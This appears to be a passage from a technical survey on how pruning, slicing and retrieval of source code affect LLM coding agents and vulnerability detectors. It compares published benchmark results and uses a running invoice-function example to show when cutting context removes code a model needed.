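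Their pruner, LaMR, gives each token two scores, one for how well it matches the question and one for whether other kept code depends on it. A small network weights the two scores. The training labels for the second score come from program analysis, which starts from the lines that the original data marked as relevant and adds definitions, imports, enclosing headers and the other branches of the same `if` or `try`. After pruning, a repair step restores missing headers, imports and closing brackets. LaMR would have two chances to recover line 5, which encloses line 6 and defines its variables. These additions make the filter more like a slicer, which follows data and control dependences.

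With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent using LaMR solved 359 issues with 30.5% fewer tokens than the unpruned agent. Claude Opus 4.6 was a harder test, because even without pruning it used only 467,000 tokens per issue and solved 378 issues. With SWE-Pruner, it solved 383 but used 6.6% more tokens. With LaMR, it solved 380 and used 3.0% fewer. The differences in solved issues are again small enough to be chance.

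Wang and colleagues say they reran SWE-Pruner, but their Claude Sonnet 4.5 results match the original ones to every printed digit, including the number of steps. Two separate runs would almost never agree so closely, so the Sonnet 4.5 comparison probably reuses the original figures. The Opus 4.6 results don't have this problem, because there were no earlier ones to reuse.

They attribute the extra tokens to a strong agent rereading files after needed code is deleted. But with SWE-Pruner, the agent took fewer steps per issue (26.8, down from 30.9) and used about 23% more tokens per step. The agent may instead have taken in more code from a pruned file than a targeted search would have returned, if it had the same advice to read whole files.

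### Reading relevance from the coding model

SWE-Pruner's developers later questioned whether it needed a second model. In *SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), they point out that the coding model already processes every line it reads, so its internal states may show which lines matter.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled about 155,000 lines of command output as worth keeping or not. Qwen3-Coder-Next processed the same output, and a linear classifier was fitted to the vectors from its last layer, averaged over each line. On agent runs it had not seen, the classifier ranked a line worth keeping above one that wasn't 83% of the time. Its best F1 score was 0.63, compared with 0.46 for keeping every line.

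SWE-Pruner Pro replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network attached to the coding model, whose weights do not change. The network estimates the probability that each token is worth keeping, and keeps a line only if more than half its tokens score above 0.5. With the invented scores, this rule would delete line 11 of the invoice function because only four of its 13 tokens pass, although the line's average score is above 0.5. The network also accounts for the number of lines in the output, since losing three lines out of five does far more damage than losing three out of 300.

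SWE-Pruner deletes lines before the agent sees them, whereas SWE-Pruner Pro waits until the agent has read the full output and decided what to do next. The shorter version then replaces the full output in the conversation, so a wrong deletion can hurt later steps but not that first decision.

Line-by-line accuracy was a poor guide to whether the remaining code was usable. Three ways of training the network gave almost the same F1 score, about 0.59, but a judge model rated the usefulness of their outputs at 6.4, 5.3 and 3.0 out of 10.

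The SWE-bench Verified results are the strongest evidence against expecting better answers from these filters.

| Pruning method | MiMo-V2-Flash: issues solved | MiMo-V2-Flash: input tokens | Qwen3-Coder-Next: issues solved | Qwen3-Coder-Next: input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | – | 341 | – |
| SWE-Pruner | 347 | +14.9% | 320 | −8.0% |
| SWE-Pruner Pro | 345 | +7.4% | 335 | −13.5% |
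| LongCodeZip | 344 | +6.6% | 288 | −11.1% |
| Retrieved chunks | 338 | +14.1% | 330 | −9.5% |

Every method increased both the number of issues solved and the tokens used with MiMo-V2-Flash, and reduced both with Qwen3-Coder-Next. SWE-Pruner's changes of 21 issues in each direction are about three times what would be expected from the noise estimate above. But all four methods are compared with the same unpruned run for each model, so a lucky or unlucky run would shift all four comparisons together. A second unpruned run for each model would help show whether these differences are real.

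The three papers test SWE-Pruner on five models. Compared with the unpruned agent, it solved more issues on four models and fewer on one, and it used fewer tokens on three and more on two. The original result with two models therefore does not generalize well, even for the token saving. The later figures are more credible because SWE-Pruner's own developers reported them.

SWE-Pruner Pro did better on tasks that required only reading, not editing. It cut token use by 7–39% in all six tests with the same two models, and answer quality changed little. It increased the model's text generation time by 8.4%. It needs access to the model's internal states, so developers who rent a closed model cannot add it.

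### Ranking functions by how well they predict the task

LongCodeZip needs no training. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2025) designed it partly for code that a similarity search would miss. In one of their examples, a developer wants a `train_model` function that depends on settings in a `Config` class. The two share few words, so a similarity search may leave `Config` out.

LongCodeZip splits a program into functions and classes and measures how much each one helps a language model predict the text of the task. The measure uses perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text easy to predict. For a task q of N tokens and a piece of code c,

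PPL(q | c) = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(qᵢ | earlier tokens of q, c))

and the relevance of c is PPL(q) − PPL(q | c), the drop in perplexity when the code is in view. If a task has a perplexity of 20 alone and 12 after the model has read `Config`, then `Config` scores 8.

The method keeps the highest-scoring functions that fit a token budget and replaces the others with placeholders. It then splits each remaining function into blocks, starting a new block where a line is much harder to predict than its neighbours. It gives more relevant functions a larger share of the budget, and within each function it keeps the set of blocks with the greatest total relevance that fits that share.

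Most of the benefit came from choosing the right functions. In a code completion test with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the full method scored 57.6 on a measure of similarity to the correct line. Choosing functions by resemblance lowered the score to 49.7, and choosing them at random lowered it to 39.8. Leaving the chosen functions untrimmed lowered the full method's score by only 1.5 points. This fits MalTotal's result that whole functions worked better than sliced lines alone.

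Two older methods show how much the purpose of the compression matters. DietCode (2022) shortened inputs for CodeBERT, which could read only 512 tokens. It kept the statements and tokens to which CodeBERT paid most attention, and cut computation by 40% with little loss in code search and summarization. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) objected in *Natural Is the Best* that attention patterns depend on the model and its training data, so a token's importance should depend on the code instead. Their method, SlimCode, deletes tokens by category. Removing symbols such as brackets and operators, which made up 51% of tokens, lowered CodeBERT's code-search performance by only 2.8%, while removing variables, which made up 15%, lowered it by 12.5%. SlimCode also ran 133 times faster than DietCode.

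These savings suit search, where a model only needs to recognize what a function is about. Without its symbols, line 10 of the invoice function becomes `total total 1 tax_rate`, which still suggests a tax calculation but no longer shows whether to add or multiply. When Shi and colleagues applied both methods to code completion, the results were close to those from deleting lines at random. The table gives the share of lines that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B completed exactly.

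| Code supplied | Exact matches | Times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | – |
| Random lines | 12.4% | 4.5 |
| SlimCode | 12.2% | 4.5 |
| DietCode | 13.2% | 3.4 |
| Functions found by similarity search | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| LongCodeZip | 32.4% | 4.3 |
| Everything | 31.8% | 1 |

LongCodeZip appears to lose nothing here, but a later comparison did not reproduce that result. SWE-Pruner, which shares two authors with LongCodeZip, reports that the same model on the same task completed 28.0% of lines exactly with LongCodeZip and 40.5% with the full code. The full-code scores in the two papers differ by almost nine points, so the test conditions must have differed.

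### Models that write slices

A model can also be trained to predict a formal slice. SliceT5 (He et al., 2025) and SliceFormer (He et al., 2026) are small models trained on programs paired with slices from conventional tools. Each takes a program, a variable and a line number, and writes out the slice.

The table shows the percentage of programs for which each slicer's output exactly matched the correct slice. CodeNet and LeetCode are collections of solutions to programming problems. The slicers were trained only on CodeNet.

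| Slicer | CodeNet, Java | CodeNet, Python | LeetCode, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted to reason step by step | 14.0% | 13.0% | – |
| NS-slicer (better of two versions) | 85.8% | 61.3% | 11% |
| Same small model (CodeT5+), ordinary training | 87.2% | 77.2% | 7% |
| SliceT5 | 91.3% | – | 14% |
| SliceFormer | 92.2% | 83.2% | – |

Exact matching is strict because one extra line counts as a failure. GPT-5, a 2025 model, still found 60% of the required Java statements. The LeetCode results in the last column are more worrying. The 100 LeetCode programs average 35 lines, compared with 19 for CodeNet, and SliceT5's exact matches fell from 91% on CodeNet to 14%. It found 71% of the required statements, down from 98%. He and colleagues did not test SliceFormer on LeetCode, so it is unclear whether the newer slicer works better on unfamiliar code.

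Some incorrect slices contain text that isn't in the program, such as a misspelled variable or a long expression that repeats itself. The rest contain only statements from the program, but the wrong set of them. NS-slicer cannot make the first kind of error, because it only labels each statement as in or out of the slice. But it examines statements separately, so when `ch = true;` appears in two branches of a program, it treats both the same way, even if only one belongs in the slice.

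Constrained decoding reduces invented text while the model is writing. Before the model chooses each token, the software sets the score of every token that does not occur in the program to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a probability of zero. A slicer working on the invoice function could not write `discount`, because that word is not in the function. It could still invent the statement `total = total * tax_rate`, because all of its tokens occur in the function.

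A second check looks for errors like that one by comparing the syntax tree of the unfinished slice with the tree of the whole program. To calculate their similarity, the software divides the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other by the number of nodes in the larger tree, then subtracts the result from one. Each correct statement should make the slice more like the program. If the similarity falls when a statement ends, the software abandons that version of the slice and continues with another.

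The two checks do not measure whether a statement from the program is relevant. Adding any missing statement from the program raises the similarity, and the complete program would get a perfect score. This may explain why the gains were modest for models that had only ordinary training. On Java, the checks raised exact matches from 75.3% to 78.4% for CodeLlama-7B and from 80.6% to 83.1% for Qwen3-8B.

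SliceT5's rule against outputting tokens absent from the input and its copy mechanism, which lets the model copy a token from the input instead of choosing one from its vocabulary, mattered more on unfamiliar code. On LeetCode, exact matches fell from 14% to 7% without the rule, and from 14% to 4% without the copy mechanism. The test had only 100 programs, so these are differences of seven and ten slices.

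A model needs training to choose the right statements. SliceFormer is trained on about a million functions before it is trained on slices. In one task, it has to reorder statements that do not depend on each other. In another, it has to fill in the hidden places where a variable gets its value and where the program uses it. Both tasks teach the data dependences that a slicer follows.

Conventional slicers produced the ground truth for all these tests, so a trained model is most useful where those tools cannot run, such as on the incomplete code that SliceMate is designed for. He et al. tested SliceT5 on such code by damaging the CodeNet programs. Its exact-match rate stayed at 91.0% without the class wrapper and 89.1% without semicolons, but fell to 79.1% with missing or unmatched braces, which mark where a branch or loop ends.

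Input length is a tighter limit. SliceT5 accepts 256 tokens and SliceFormer accepts 512, or roughly 25 and 50 lines of code at 10 tokens per line. Code that short already fits in any current context window.

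## When does cutting context remove something the model needed?

A pruner can keep code that does not matter or delete code that does. *Context precision* is the share of the supplied code that the model needed, and *context recall* is the share of the needed code that the model received. If S is the supplied code and N the needed code, then

precision = |S ∩ N| / |S| and recall = |S ∩ N| / |N|

Precision and recall here refer to lines, functions or files of input, not to a detector's alarms and flaws. Cutting more code usually raises precision but may lower recall.

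### A check in the caller

Suppose that one other function in the program calls the invoice function:

```
20  def bill_customer(items, log):
21      for name, qty, price in items:
22          if qty < 0 or price < 0:
23              raise ValueError(name)
24      return invoice_total(items, 0.2, log)
```

Suppose a reviewer asks whether an order can produce a negative bill. In the whole program it can't, because `bill_customer` rejects an order such as ten pens at 2.00 and minus one desk at 300.00 before the calculation starts. From the eight-line slice alone, a negative bill seems possible, since that order adds up to −280, or −336 with tax. A model needs both the slice and the five lines of the caller to answer correctly. The table assumes that both functions are in a 200-line file.

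| Code supplied | Lines | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice of `invoice_total` | 8 | 62% | 100% |
| All of `invoice_total` | 13 | 62% | 62% |
| Slice that continues into the caller | 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Whole file | 200 | 100% | 6.5% |

Two of these inputs have 13 lines, but only one of them supports the right answer. The eight-line slice lost the check because it stopped at the edge of the function. Line 24 is control dependent on the test on line 22, because the exception prevents the call, so a slicer that followed calls backwards would keep the check, as Weiser's definition requires. *TypePro* (2026), which presents a system for inferring the types of variables, attributes the limited success of earlier slicing tools on that task to their poor handling of dependences between functions.

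A model may give no sign that something is missing. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) treats a model's conclusion about a fragment as a conclusion about some *completion* of it, which the model builds from the prompt, the surrounding code and its training. Given only `invoice_total`, one model might assume that callers check their orders and another that they don't, without either having read the caller. Conventional analysis handles absent code by requiring a specification of what that code may do. Here, a one-line note that quantities and prices are never negative could replace the caller and use far fewer tokens, provided someone had checked it.

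Including extra code to avoid missing something can go just as wrong. When Sepidband and colleagues used rules to select files for a repair model, some inputs reached 8 million tokens, about eight times the largest common context window. When they asked a language model to select individual lines instead, it returned as many as 209,939.

### Callers, callees and the cause of a flaw

Two studies from 2026 gave models code from outside the function under review, and they seem to disagree about whether it helps.

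*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) begins with a real flaw that resembles the invoice problem. In libgit2, a library for working with Git repositories, a function that parses data packets reports success on an empty packet but returns a null pointer, which points to nothing. A function in another file relies on the reported success and reads the packet's type without checking the pointer. The parser looks harmless on its own, because the null pointer could be a deliberate signal that its caller handles.

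Lira and colleagues tested how much such context helps on 509 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. They asked four inexpensive models whether each function was vulnerable, showing them the function alone, with the functions it calls (its callees), or with the functions that call it (its callers). In C, the extra code roughly doubled the average prompt, from 2,367 tokens to 4,785 with callees and 4,586 with callers. The table gives the share of functions that each model flagged as vulnerable, and each cell compares the same functions with and without the added code.

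| Model | Alone → with callees | Alone → with callers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% → 97.9% | 96.8% → 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 95.5% | 99.3% → 96.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% → 84.2% | 87.8% → 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8% → 54.0% | 70.6% → 69.2% |

Lira and colleagues made 12 comparisons. Eight tested the effect of adding callees or callers to the prompt, and four compared callees with callers. Only three of the 12 differences were statistically significant. GPT-4.1 Mini did worse with callees than without them, and GPT-5 Mini did worse with callers than without them. GPT-4.1 Mini also flagged fewer functions with callees (46.5%) than with callers (68.2%). The researchers count all three results as favoring less context, but the third compares two enlarged prompts of similar length. Adding code therefore significantly hurt performance in two of the eight tests and significantly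 improved it in none.

Even those two results are hard to interpret because every function in the test set was vulnerable. Accuracy was therefore the same as recall, and a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. High recall can come with many false alarms, as LLMxCPG's did on SVEN. Extra code might help a model recognise safe functions, as the check in `bill_customer` should, but a test without safe functions would count only the vulnerable ones the model stopped flagging. The models may also have seen these published vulnerabilities in training.

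One practitioner scored 986 of the models' explanations, but all of them came from prompts containing only the function, so the scores can't show whether the models understood more with the extra code.

In *ChainVul*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose which code to add based on its role in the flaw. For each of 1,000 vulnerabilities, mainly in C and C++, they recorded a *root cause chain*, which contains the statements without which the flaw could not occur, the statements that connect them, and the conditions under which a bad value arises, spreads and does harm. To build the chain, a language model started from the lines that the fix changed and queried Joern for related code. It stopped when the behaviour of every important function was clear from its name or body. The final input contained the whole functions and definitions in which the chain's statements appear.

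In one example, a function that fetches message headers calls a helper function to reserve memory. The helper returns a null pointer if there are no headers, and the first function then uses that pointer. The fix changed only the first function, so an input limited to the changed function omits the helper. The changed function has 67 direct callers and callees, and only the helper is relevant to the bug. Supplying all 67 along with the changed function would give 100% recall and about 3% precision, counted in functions.

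The chain added code to 59.7% of the samples. In a test of GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B and two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 300 samples, F1 on the samples with added code rose by 7.5–13.0% compared with inputs that held only the code the fix changed. Paired accuracy rose by 5.9–15.8%. A pair counts as correct only if the model reports the flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the fixed one, so always answering "vulnerable" would score zero.

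The two studies are compatible if the results depend on the relevance of the added code, not its amount. Lira and colleagues added every direct caller or callee they could find, whether or not the flaw involved it, and they cite earlier research in which only 24.3% of real vulnerabilities spanned several functions. Sun and colleagues added only code that took part in the flaw. Their inputs contained 97.4% of the key statements in a median of 2,200 tokens. Whole files, or all callers and callees within one or two steps, were 3 to 100 times as long and still contained fewer of the key statements. Similarly, in RepoReasoner, the files that a test used helped models more than search results with three times as many tokens.

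This explanation has not been tested directly, because no experiment compares relevant and indiscriminate additions on the same model and the same flaws. Sun and colleagues measured what the long inputs contained but did not ask a model to find flaws in them. Part of their gain also comes from the scoring, which counts a report only if it cites every key statement. A model can't cite a statement in a function it never saw. The chains also rely on the published vulnerability report and the fix, which nobody has when looking for an unknown flaw.

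The type of flaw is a rough guide to when outside code matters. With GPT-5.5, outside code tended to matter more for flaws that depend on a sequence of operations, such as freeing the same memory twice, using memory after freeing it, or looping forever. It mattered less for wrong calculations and injection attacks, where a single statement is often enough to tell whether the code is flawed.

### Putting the repository in the prompt

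A developer can avoid most selection errors by giving the model as much of the repository as fits in its context window. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini models in *Putting It All into Context*, using no search tools or command line. In a single response, the model reasoned through the issue, copied out the relevant code and wrote a fix. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each approach resolved. Agentless follows a fixed series of steps to find and repair the code, while CodeAct is an agent that explores the repository.

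| Approach | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Repository in the prompt | 38.0% | 50.8% |
| Agentless, adapted to Gemini | 32.0% | 47.8% |
| CodeAct | 18.8% | 46.4% |

Jiang and colleagues describe putting the whole repository in context as giving up precision for recall. If a search tool misses the faulty file, a single-response repair has no chance of being correct, whereas a model with the whole repository in view can still find the file while reasoning. That model was also better at search. When asked to name the six most relevant files, it left out a needed one in 75 of 500 issues, compared with 88 for Agentless's combination of prompts and embeddings. Voting over eight attempts reduced the misses to 62.

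The result also weakens Raju and colleagues' conclusion that models cannot reason directly over 64,000 tokens, since Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from inputs of up to two million. Jiang and colleagues had the model write each edit as a passage to find and the text to replace it with, so it never had to count lines. In a trial on 100 issues without the final selection among patches, the model solved 32 when told to reason step by step and 9 without that instruction.

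But the model received a reduced version of the repository. Only 21.2% of the issues had a full repository that fitted in two million tokens. Removing tests, files in other languages, comments and documentation strings raised the share to 85.0%. For the rest, the model ranked files by name and the software kept as many as would fit. This file-level pruning kept the files that needed changing 98.8% of the time. Removing comments and documentation strings also seems to have helped. It cut the average input from about 2 million tokens to 1.4 million, and the model solved 32 of the 100 trial issues instead of 27. The difference of five issues could be chance, but there is no sign that the model needed the deleted text.

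Agents also did better with a model that suited them. CodeAct with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 58.0% of the issues, compared with 48.6% for a two-stage version of the long-prompt method in which Gemini chose six files and Claude 3.7 wrote the repair. The long prompt cost $2.60 per issue, while CodeAct cost $0.87 and Agentless $0.25. Jiang and colleagues estimate that caching would cut the long prompt's cost to about $0.73 for later questions about the same code.

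The 2026 models have had no equally direct test on SWE-bench, but related evidence favours moderate cutting. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) continues the work with GPT-5-mini, with the repair input limited to 100,000 tokens. At that limit, about 91% of the files that needed changing were present. At 20,000 tokens, the share fell below 70%, and a model can't edit a file it hasn't been given. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 and found that, with about the same number of tokens, agents fixed more issues when they picked a few whole files than when they used more files trimmed by compressors such as SWE-Pruner.

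### What agents find and then leave out

An agent chooses what to read, so it can make the same errors as a pruner. *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) measures these errors on 1,136 issues from 66 projects in eight languages. For each issue, experienced developers started from the original fix and marked the code it depended on. To check that the marked code was sufficient, they gave it to GPT-5 and looked for at least one working patch in five attempts. Another developer then removed any redundant code.

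Before submitting a fix, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. The table compares those lists with the developers' selections for 500 of the issues. All four models ran in the same simple agent. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

| Model | Files | Functions and classes | Lines | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 / 66.5 | 63.1 / 44.9 | 58.8 / 37.4 | 53.0% |
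| GPT-5 | 68.2 / 70.9 | 64.5 / 36.9 | 60.6 / 30.1 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 66.0 / 69.3 | 47.8 / 57.6 | 40.4 / 48.5 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7 / 75.2 | 39.3 / 63.2 | 31.3 / 52.9 | 36.4% |

The benchmark's developers conclude that all the models favour recall over precision. Their figures support this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 at levels finer than whole files, but Devstral 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher precision than recall at every level. Those two also solved the fewest issues. The models rank in the same order by file recall as by issues solved, which suggests that missing code does more harm than extra code. Four models are too few to establish that, and a stronger model may be better at both searching and repairing.

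The pattern was similar but weaker when the researchers ran GPT-5 in five agents. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, had the lowest file precision (33.6%) and solved the most issues (51.2%). The other four solved 45.2–49.0%, so its lead was small.

Agents also left needed code they had already opened out of their final lists. GPT-5 omitted 17.9% of it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.1% and Devstral 2 43.5%. The agents wrote these lists themselves and may have used unlisted code in the patch, so the figures are an upper limit on how much needed code they ignored.

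Leaving out a single method can be enough to break a patch. In Requests, a Python library for web requests, setting a header to `None` sent the word "None" instead of leaving the header out. Prometheus read the two methods that store and look up values in a dictionary class, but not the method that creates the dictionary. Its patch created one from a generator, which yields items one at a time, although the unread method required a complete mapping. Headers disappeared and 26 tests failed. The developers' fix filtered out the `None` values after the program had built the dictionary. MalTotal did better with whole functions than with sliced lines, but whole functions were not enough here because the missing rule was in another method of the same class.

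Another agent, OpenHands, worked on a bug in how the web framework Django handled time zones for several databases. Its keyword search led it to the MySQL code. Although it reproduced the bug with SQLite, it fixed only the MySQL version and left the SQLite and Oracle versions unchanged. A slice starting from the MySQL code would probably have left out the other two versions as well. Parallel versions of a function do not call one another or share values, so following data and control dependences from one need not lead to the others.

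Sun and colleagues found fewer gaps in what agents read when looking for vulnerabilities. In 100 samples, the agents had read 95.6% of the key statements when they caught the flaw and 87.2% when they missed it. Hiding all the irrelevant code and telling the agents where to look improved their results only slightly. In most of the misses, the agents already had the evidence in their context, so a better extract would not have helped.

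### Needs that text similarity misses

Tools that supply code to an agent often rank it by resemblance to the question, but the next file the agent needs may look nothing like the question. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests this with 345 search tasks built from the records of 25 projects. In each task, a search tool must find the tests affected by a proposed change, the other files that a reviewer's comment concerns, the cause of a failed test, or the other files that must change because of an edit.

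Similarity search had the most trouble with failed tests. The error output usually names the test and nearby functions but not the source file that contains the fault. The table shows how much of the needed code each method ranked among its top 20 files. RepoMap ranks files without embeddings, using their paths, their symbols and the references between them.

| Method | All four tasks | Failed tests only |
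|---|---|---|
| RepoMap (program structure) | 63.3% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (similarity) | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B (similarity) | 63.1% | 50.5% |
| Jina embeddings, 0.5B (similarity) | 48.2% | 26.1% |

In two failures from Gin, a Go web framework, RepoMap found the faulty files, `response_writer.go` and `errors.go`, while both Qwen models missed them. But when a reviewer commented on a test in the Hypothesis project, RepoMap ranked that test first, although the agent already had it and needed the core module and the engine behind it. Merging the rankings of RepoMap and the larger Qwen model raised the score on failed tests to 88.0%, so the two approaches miss different files.

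Most of the cutting remains after the right file is found. The typical needed file had 515 lines, and the evidence took up a median of 27 lines, or 4.7%, so a perfect slice could remove almost all of the file. But when Qin and Xie filled an 8,000-character budget with the passages that each method ranked highest, the best method supplied only 9.2% of the lines marked as evidence. Even the ranking methods that often found the right file would be poor at choosing which lines to keep.

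Agents that could search still missed needed files. On the 287 tasks that did not involve the effects of an edit, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini opened none of the needed files in 35.2% of cases. OpenAI's Codex agent missed them all in 27.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.3% with GPT-5.5. Some of these may not be real misses, because the labels do not cover every file that could have helped.

Qin and Xie ran a small experiment with Codex and GPT-5.5 to test how much the starting files matter. The agent began 45 tasks with different sets of files in view, could search for more, and then submitted up to three. Its F1 score, which measures how well its choice matched the files needed, was 0.32 with no starting files, 0.34 with random irrelevant ones, 0.37–0.40 with files from a search tool, and 0.63 with the right files. Irrelevant starting files did no visible harm, apparently because the agent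 kept looking. It made 8.5 tool calls on average, compared with 3.7 when it started with no files. Qin and Xie ran each case only once and did not ask the agent to repair anything, so the scores measure its choice of files, not the quality of any fix.

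## Do slices make a model's answers easier to explain and check?

Even when a slice contains all the code needed to answer a question, someone still has to decide whether to believe the model's answer. Advocates of slicing say that it makes answers more interpretable, which covers three separate claims: a short input is easier to inspect, people can trace the answer to particular lines, and the model's explanation is *faithful*, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its answer.

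Suppose a model is given the eight-line invoice slice and asked what a customer owes for five desks at 300.00 each with a tax rate of 0.2. It answers 1,710, explaining that line 9 takes 5% off and line 10 adds the tax. A reader can check this explanation against the eight lines in a minute, and can delete line 9 and ask again to see whether the answer changes. But the model might have guessed the discount from invoice programs in its training data and then written a plausible explanation.

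A slice limits the code that an answer can draw on. If the model mentions a rounding rule that was not in its input, the reader can see that by checking the slice. The model can still draw on its training, though, and a short input does not make an explanation faithful.

### People reading slices

The best-known evidence about people is a 1982 experiment by Weiser in which programmers recognised the slice relevant to a bug they had just fixed. Nobody had shown them a slice while they were debugging, so Weiser inferred that they had put it together in their heads. The experiment did not test whether giving people a ready-made slice helps them.

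Later experiments on whether slicing speeds up debugging had mixed results. *Revisiting Program Slicing with Ownership-Based Information Flow* (Crichton, 2022) recounts that Weiser and his colleague Lyle could not show that a slicing tool shortened debugging. If anything, its users took slightly longer. In a study by Kusumoto and colleagues, 34 students debugged six Pascal programs of about 40 lines each. Those with a slicer took 41 minutes, compared with 49 for those without.

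Crichton then built a slicer for the Rust language that fades out the code unrelated to whatever the programmer selects. He gave 18 developers three programs to debug, with the slicer switched on for two of the programs. In one program, a function split a web address into parts, and some code near the end removed a part without putting it back. Developers with the slicer suspected that code 3.5 minutes sooner on average, because the slice drew their attention to it.

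The slicer did not help with a second program, which calculated a median by dividing by the length of the wrong list. A slice shows only what affects a value, so it left out the right list, which the program should have used. A person checking a model's answer against a slice could miss the same kind of error.

The largest study is by Papotti, Tuma and Massacci (2025), in *On the effects of program slicing for vulnerability detection during code inspection*. Between 2017 and 2023, they asked 236 master's students to find the vulnerable lines in Java files from the Apache Tomcat web server. Some students got the original file and others a slice of it. Students with a slice were more likely to find at least one vulnerable line. Among the students who found something, both groups identified the exact lines equally well, but the slice group did better when the researchers also accepted answers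 within three lines of the vulnerable ones.

The researchers computed each slice from the correct starting lines, which a reviewer looking for an unknown flaw would not know. The students and Crichton's developers also searched for bugs themselves. None of these experiments measured how well people check an answer a model has already given.

### Deleting lines to see what changes

In a deletion test, the tester asks the model a question, removes a line from the input and asks again. If the answer changes, it depended on that line. The table applies the test to the invoice slice and the order for five desks. The test removes lines 8 and 9 together because Python does not allow an `if` with no body.

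| Lines removed | What the remaining code returns | What it means if the model still answers 1,710 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710 | – |
| 8 and 9 | 1,800 | It assumed a discount that the code no longer contains |
| 10 | 1,425 | It assumed that the function adds tax |
| 2 | Nothing, because the program stops with an error | It assumed that the total starts at zero |

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret when the deleted lines don't affect the result. For the ten pens and one desk, the amount is 384 with or without lines 8 and 9, so removing them can't show whether the model read them. The same information may also appear in more than one place. If a comment above line 9 mentioned the 5% discount, removing either the comment or lines 8 and 9 might not change the answer, and the tester would have to remove all of them together.

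The number of line combinations to test grows quickly with the length of the code. The slice contains 28 pairs of lines, the full function 78 and a 200-line file 19,900. Each test also needs repeating, because a model's answers can vary between identical runs. Slices therefore reduce the number of tests needed to trace an answer to particular lines, but the tests cover only the code that the slicer kept.

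Deletion is not the only way to estimate which lines matter. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, worked from the internal calculations of three small detectors. They used attention weights and two methods that trace a model's output back to its input tokens, then added up the scores on each line. They compared those scores with the lines that were actually vulnerable:

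alignment = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ)

Here rₗ is the relevance of line l to the detector's verdict, scaled from 0 to 1, and gₗ is 1 for a vulnerable line and 0 for any other. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows the detectors trained and tested on BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions.

| Detector | F1 score | Alignment, across four versions of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.09–0.12 |
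| LineVul | 0.91 | 0.09–0.12 |
| CodeT5-Small | 0.93 | 0.08–0.12 |

The two strongest detectors usually classified functions correctly but aligned no better with the vulnerable lines than the weakest one did. In one example, the flaw was a call to `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking that it fits. A version of CodeBERT trained on another collection, Devign, correctly flagged the function. However, the flawed line had a relevance of only 0.35, compared with a combined 7.39 for the other lines, including high scores on a nearby call to `memcpy`. Of the 10,018 vulnerable functions in Devign, 766 contain `memcpy` and 36 contain `strcpy`, so the detector may have learned to treat `memcpy` as a sign of a vulnerability.

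The low scores exaggerate the problem, because the formula also penalises a detector for using code that it needs. Suppose line 9 of the invoice function is wrong, and a detector assigns a relevance of 1 to that line and 0.5 to each of the other seven lines in the slice. The alignment is 1/(1 + 3.5), or 0.22, even though all of those lines can affect the total. The detectors also read at most 512 tokens. This limit truncated 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions and may have cut off some of the flawed lines.

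### Marking suspicious code before the model reads it

Tracing can also come first, so that the language model reads only the code that a model that needs less compute found suspicious. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this for malicious Python packages in *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models*. They turn each package into a graph whose nodes are modules, classes and functions and whose edges are calls and other dependences. A language model writes rules for sensitive behaviour, and each node records which rules its code matches. A graph neural network, which learns from nodes and their connections, then learns to separate malicious packages from harmless ones. Its training data labels only whole packages, not individual functions.

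For each package that the network flags, the system looks for the parts responsible. It gives every node and edge a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to keep the network's verdict at "malicious", with a penalty for each part kept. This resembles a deletion test, except that it tests all the parts together and can remove them partially. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then receives the code connected by the 20 highest-weighted edges, judges whether it is malicious and describes what it does.

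The researchers compared these descriptions with the ones GPT-4o wrote when it received the packages directly. GPT-4o also scored the descriptions, and two security practitioners who rated a subset largely agreed with its scores. The quality score in the table averages ratings of how well a description identifies the type of threat, follows the steps of the attack and points to specific code.

| Package size | Direct: quality score | Direct: malicious packages caught | Marked code: quality score | Marked code: malicious packages caught |
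|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.58 | 97.4% | 3.37 | 99.3% |
| Medium | 3.12 | 98.3% | 3.23 | 97.5% |
| Large | 2.41 | 67.3% | 2.98 | 87.2% |

Marking appears to improve explanations of large packages, but the scores may have risen because the system detected more of the malicious ones. The system leaves the description blank when it judges a package harmless, and the scores are consistent with missed packages receiving zero. If they did, the large packages that GPT-4o detected would average about 3.6 without marking and 3.4 with it. For small packages, marking lowered the score for following the steps of the attack from 3.31 to 2.84, perhaps because the selection left out some of the steps.

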